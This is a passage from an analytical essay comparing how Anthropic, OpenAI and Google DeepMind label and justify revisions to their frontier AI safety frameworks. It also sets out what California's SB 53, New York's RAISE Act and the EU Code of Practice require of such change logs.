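Stein-Perlman also accused Anthropic of changing a rule before revising the policy. Version 1.0 placed a model at ASL-3 if it succeeded at more than 50% of a set of autonomy tasks. In its report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic called its test on five such tasks a "yellow line", meaning a warning set below the real threshold. Stein-Perlman took this to mean that Anthropic had quietly turned the threshold itself into a warning.

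Another commenter went through the texts and disagreed, arguing that the 50% mark applied to a class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The five tasks were only a sample of that class, the commenter said, so Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. Stein-Perlman accepted this, apologised, and kept the criticism in a footnote marked as wrong.

The same commenter still doubted that the sample worked as a warning. A model that can do exactly half of all such tasks has an even chance of solving at most two out of five, because 16 of the 32 possible combinations of passes and failures give that result. The commenter suspected that Anthropic had either chosen a poor test or decided that the tasks were unusually easy without saying so in its report.

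A second claim of this kind, made in a comment under the post, is that Anthropic had promised a list in connection with its ASL-3 security commitments and RAND's report on protecting model weights. RAND published its report in late May 2024, and the list never appeared. Anthropic did publish a long description of its planned ASL-3 security measures on the day version 2.0 took effect, but whether that kept the promise is debatable, since Anthropic called the description non-binding.

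### Labels that make a change sound smaller

An edit that changes the outcome of even one case does more than clarify a rule. By this standard, most of the labels below are inaccurate.

| Label and source | What changed | A case with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Minor" and "clarifying": Anthropic's web page, version 2.1 | A new weapons threshold; the AI research threshold split in two | A model that gives substantial help to a modest state weapons programme now crosses a threshold of its own |
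| "Minor": Anthropic's web page, version 2.2 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 Security Standard | A skilled employee with no ties to a state steals the weights |
| "Minor": Anthropic's web page, version 3.1 | The standard of comparison for AI progress | Progress without AI slows down, and AI doubles the slower rate |
| "Minor": Anthropic's web page, version 3.1 | Anthropic's freedom to pause, spelled out | None |
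| "Clarify": OpenAI, item 12 | The board's part in choosing advisers | Leadership appoints an adviser without consulting the board |
| "More detail": OpenAI, item 6 | Tests of fine-tuned models | OpenAI keeps a model's weights and skips the fine-tuned test |
| "More detail": Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | When to reassess a model | A stronger version goes without a full assessment |

On its web page, Anthropic applies the label "minor updates clarifying" to all of version 2.1, but the label fits the changes poorly. The version added a threshold, which made the policy stricter and went beyond clarifying the old thresholds. It also dropped a promise about tests for the next safety level, which made the policy looser, and the web page doesn't mention this change.

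The insider change differs in that Anthropic described it well but gave it a doubtful label. Right after calling the revision minor, Anthropic gives the old and new scope and supplies a redline. The edit changed only one footnote, but its effect was not minor, because that footnote defines which thieves the standard must protect against. A careful reader would have missed nothing, but someone scanning the page for important changes could well have skipped this one.

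Companies may use words like "clarification" in good faith. The people who write a policy know what they meant, so new wording that matches their intention seems to them like a clarification, even if outsiders read the old text differently. This probably explains Anthropic's two differing accounts of version 3.1, but it is less likely to explain cases where a duty disappears altogether.

### The defence of a selective log

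The general defence of incomplete change logs is that listing every altered phrase would make the important changes hard to find. Google's framework, for example, grew from 16 pages to 20 between versions 3.0 and 3.1. Both versions are public, so anyone who distrusts the selection of changes can compare them.

How well this defence works depends on what each company promised. OpenAI offered a list of only key changes, so its omissions break no promise. Google lists changes under the heading "Past Updates and Changes", which doesn't imply that the list is complete. Anthropic promised much more in version 2.0, where it committed to "record any differences" from the previous version in a change log, so even the altered emergency exception, which Anthropic put in a footnote, needed an entry.

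A redline would address much of the criticism, but none of the three revisions compared here came with one. Among versions up to 3.3, Anthropic published redlines only for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, so readers have to make their own for the rest.

A redline of Google's version 3.1 would have made the switch from "updated" to "reviewed" easy to see. But OpenAI rewrote nearly every paragraph in its version 2, so someone reading a redline of it could easily have missed the removal of the monthly reports.

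When a developer rewrites its framework, a list of the old version's duties, each marked as kept, changed or dropped, would be more useful. OpenAI could have covered everything it omitted in eleven more lines.

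## What laws and codes require a record of revisions to say

Until 2025, each company decided for itself how much to explain about a revision. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since signed an EU code that covers these explanations, and a California law has covered them since 1 January 2026. A New York law with almost the same wording as California's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three require companies to give reasons for at least their significant changes, but none requires evidence for those reasons.

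### California and New York

The framework rules in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers must publish their frameworks and review them at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days.

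The law doesn't define a material modification, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. The rest of the section gives some guidance by listing ten subjects that a framework has to cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and internal governance. A change in what a company does about one of these is probably material, and a corrected typo surely isn't. The developer makes the first decision on the cases in between.

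"Justification" has no definition either. In ordinary use it means a little more than a purpose, since someone who justifies a decision tries to show that it was right. But an argument can do that without any data. The invented developer that raised its biology cutoff from 60% to 80% would comply if it cited the university trial, and probably also if it wrote "we have found" without giving readers anything to check. On a generous reading, it would comply even if it wrote only that the new cutoff reflects the threat model better.

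SB 53 does require something closer to evidence when a large developer releases a new frontier model. The developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It has no such duty when it changes the threshold those results are measured against. A developer could therefore justify raising a threshold in March with only an argument, then release a model in April with a full summary of how the model scored below the new threshold.

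The section also bars a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it makes them in good faith and they are reasonable at the time. So if a company explains a revision with a claim such as "we have found that", the claim has to be honest, even if nobody outside the company can test it.

The other rule lets a developer black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A developer that blacks out a test result in its justification therefore has to explain the redaction, but under this rule it could avoid explaining anything by never mentioning the result.

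New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) repeats California's duties on yearly reviews, justifications and the 30-day deadline almost word for word. The main difference for frameworks is that New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

New York may also add to these duties. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets a state office make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. The law's examples don't include evidence for revisions, but the list is open-ended, so the office could arguably ask for that evidence without a new statute.

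The penalties are modest for companies of this size. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the California rules cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

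### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while other companies have to show this some other way. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories.

The Code's chapter on safety and security has a more specific rule than either American law. For "any update" of its framework, even an immaterial one, a signatory must include a changelog "describing how and why" it made the update, with a version number and a date. The signatory must describe the change itself, so a redline alone would not be enough. Under California's law, readers have to compare the old text with the new to see what changed.

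The Code allows short entries. Under one of its general principles, the detail in a company's documentation should be proportionate to the risk, so one line would be enough for a change to the glossary but hardly enough for a new weapons threshold.

The changelog rule doesn't mention evidence, but other parts of the chapter require companies to give reasons for some of what their frameworks say. A framework must include a justification of the company's criteria for accepting risk, including its risk tiers, so a signatory that rewrites a tier must be able to justify the new one. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, along with the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

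The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, can also require a signatory to provide detailed descriptions of its model evaluations, including the results, and a record of its key decisions on risk. An official who doubted a revised threshold could ask for the tests that preceded it and compare the dates.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to each new version of its framework within five business days of approving it. It has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may first remove commercially sensitive details. A company could therefore comply fully with the Code even if only officials ever read its explanation of the changes.

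| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to explain | Material modifications | Any update | Material modifications |
| What the company owes | New framework and a justification | Changelog with how and why, version number and date | New framework and a justification |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after approval, to the AI Office | 30 days |
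| What the public sees | Both documents, with explained redactions | A summary, where necessary | Both documents, with explained redactions |
| Evidence for the change | Not required | Not required in the changelog; the AI Office can ask for test results | Not required |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

The Code also requires a signatory to assess its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has become inadequate. Serious incidents and near misses can be such grounds if they suggest that the risk from a model is no longer acceptable. The assessment must include any cases in which the company didn't follow the framework, with the reasons. The Code doesn't require companies to publish the assessment, but Anthropic's 2024 review of its first year under the RSP was roughly a public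 version of one.

METR (2025) drafted an example framework, based on the Code, that companies can copy. It has separate sections for what triggers an assessment, what the assessment contains, and the changelog.

### The separate compliance documents

Two of the three companies have written a second framework for the regulators, which complicates the question of which changes the law covers.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and presented it as the framework required by the law. The RSP remains a separate policy, so California's duty to justify changes applies most clearly to the compliance framework. SB 53 also requires the compliance framework to describe how Anthropic will revisit and update it, including any criteria that would trigger an update. If the compliance framework repeats a threshold from the RSP, changing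 that threshold in the RSP would probably mean modifying both documents.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. Counting the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has at least three relevant documents. The Code's changelog rule applies to the fuller framework, so the required explanations may be in an unpublished document.

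Section 7 of the governance framework sets out its own procedure for changes. The Safety Advisory Group and several senior staff, including the heads of preparedness and information security, may propose an update. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material updates go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland. OpenAI promises to record the changes, with justifications, in a changelog and publish it within 30 days.

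This is a firmer promise than anything in the Preparedness Framework, which lists changes in Appendix A but does not require OpenAI to justify them. It closely follows the wording of SB 53, which also covers only material updates and does not mention evidence. The May edition has no changelog, which is natural for a first edition. It also has no version number or date, so readers who save a copy will have trouble telling it from the next edition.

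OpenAI's governance framework and Preparedness Framework overlap enough that changing one may require changing the other. The governance framework's top cybersecurity tier has nearly the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, and its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons matches the High threshold. OpenAI also commits to keeping the governance framework up to date with its policies for complying with the two sets of rules. If the rewrite it announced in August 2026 moves a shared threshold, OpenAI will probably have to publish a justification in the governance framework's changelog, whatever it writes in Appendix A.

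OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its governance framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories. OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory and has set no tiers for it. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework's change log would conclude that the company had stopped treating the subject as a severe risk.

Google DeepMind keeps its public record in one document, the FSF, and the rules for updating it are in section 5.1. The rule on early reviews is very close to the Code's. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise in that section to publish justifications for its changes, but it would still have to publish them if the FSF is its framework under SB 53, which seems likely.

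With a single document, readers don't have to work out which of several texts a legal duty covers, and Google has fewer ways to argue that an unexplained change fell outside the law.

### Applying the duties to three entries

The change logs have several entries from after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's version 3.0, from February 2026, would be easy to defend because the company published a long post explaining its reasons alongside it. Three shorter entries would be harder to defend.

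Version 3.2 of Anthropic's framework (29 April 2026) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. Outside assessment and internal governance are both among SB 53's ten subjects, so the change could well be material. Of the items the Code requires, the entry for this version includes the date, the version number and how the framework changed, but not why.

Anthropic's best answer is that SB 53 applies to its compliance framework, which is a separate document from the RSP. It could also argue that giving an oversight body more power changes little about how the company manages risk until the body uses that power, or that the purpose of the change is obvious. The last argument is the weakest, because an obvious purpose is easy to write down.

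In version 3.3 of its RSP (26 May 2026), Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. If the RSP were the legal framework, this would be a material modification on almost any reading, since thresholds are central to what SB 53 covers. Anthropic's entry gives the reason in one clause, saying that the new wording tracks the threat model better. Whether one clause amounts to a justification is the hardest legal question here, and the statute doesn't settle it. A regulator could argue that the clause isn't a justification because it would fit any change to any threshold. Anthropic could reply that the statute sets no minimum length.

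Under the Code, the entry has a different weakness. It gives the "why" of the threshold change but hardly any of the "how", because it quotes neither the old wording nor the new. Anthropic's published redline supplies both, if a redline outside the changelog counts. The August Risk Report also discusses the revised threshold, but it came out well after the 30-day period ended on 25 June, so it could not serve as a timely justification.

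Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (17 April 2026) lists six changes and states a purpose for only one. To justify merging misalignment with AI research, Google could cite the body of the framework, where it explains that a model's research abilities may raise several kinds of risk at once, including misalignment and misuse. For the new tracked levels, it could cite the paragraphs it added to its September 2025 post. These justifications may be enough in California, which doesn't require them to be in any particular place. They work less well under the Code, where the reasons belong in the changelog.

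Changes that the list understates are a greater problem for Google. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer decides whether it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. Google's narrower conditions for fully reassessing a new version of a model address nearly the same question, but the log includes no reason for narrowing them. Google could respond that little changed in practice.

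Google may have made some of its unexplained edits to match SB 53. Version 3.1 replaced a requirement to update the framework yearly with one to review it yearly, and SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks yearly and update them "as appropriate". The new description of internal governance also covers a subject that SB 53 requires frameworks to address. If the law was the reason for these edits, Google could have explained each one in a few words.

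It is unclear whether any authority has questioned these entries. California's Attorney General could have acted on them from the day they appeared, but all three predate the European Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026 according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The Commission has said that for companies that signed the Code, it will concentrate on whether they adhere to it, so it could plausibly ask about the changelog rule. But the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send the AI Office, which could get a missing explanation from Google or Anthropic without the public hearing of it.
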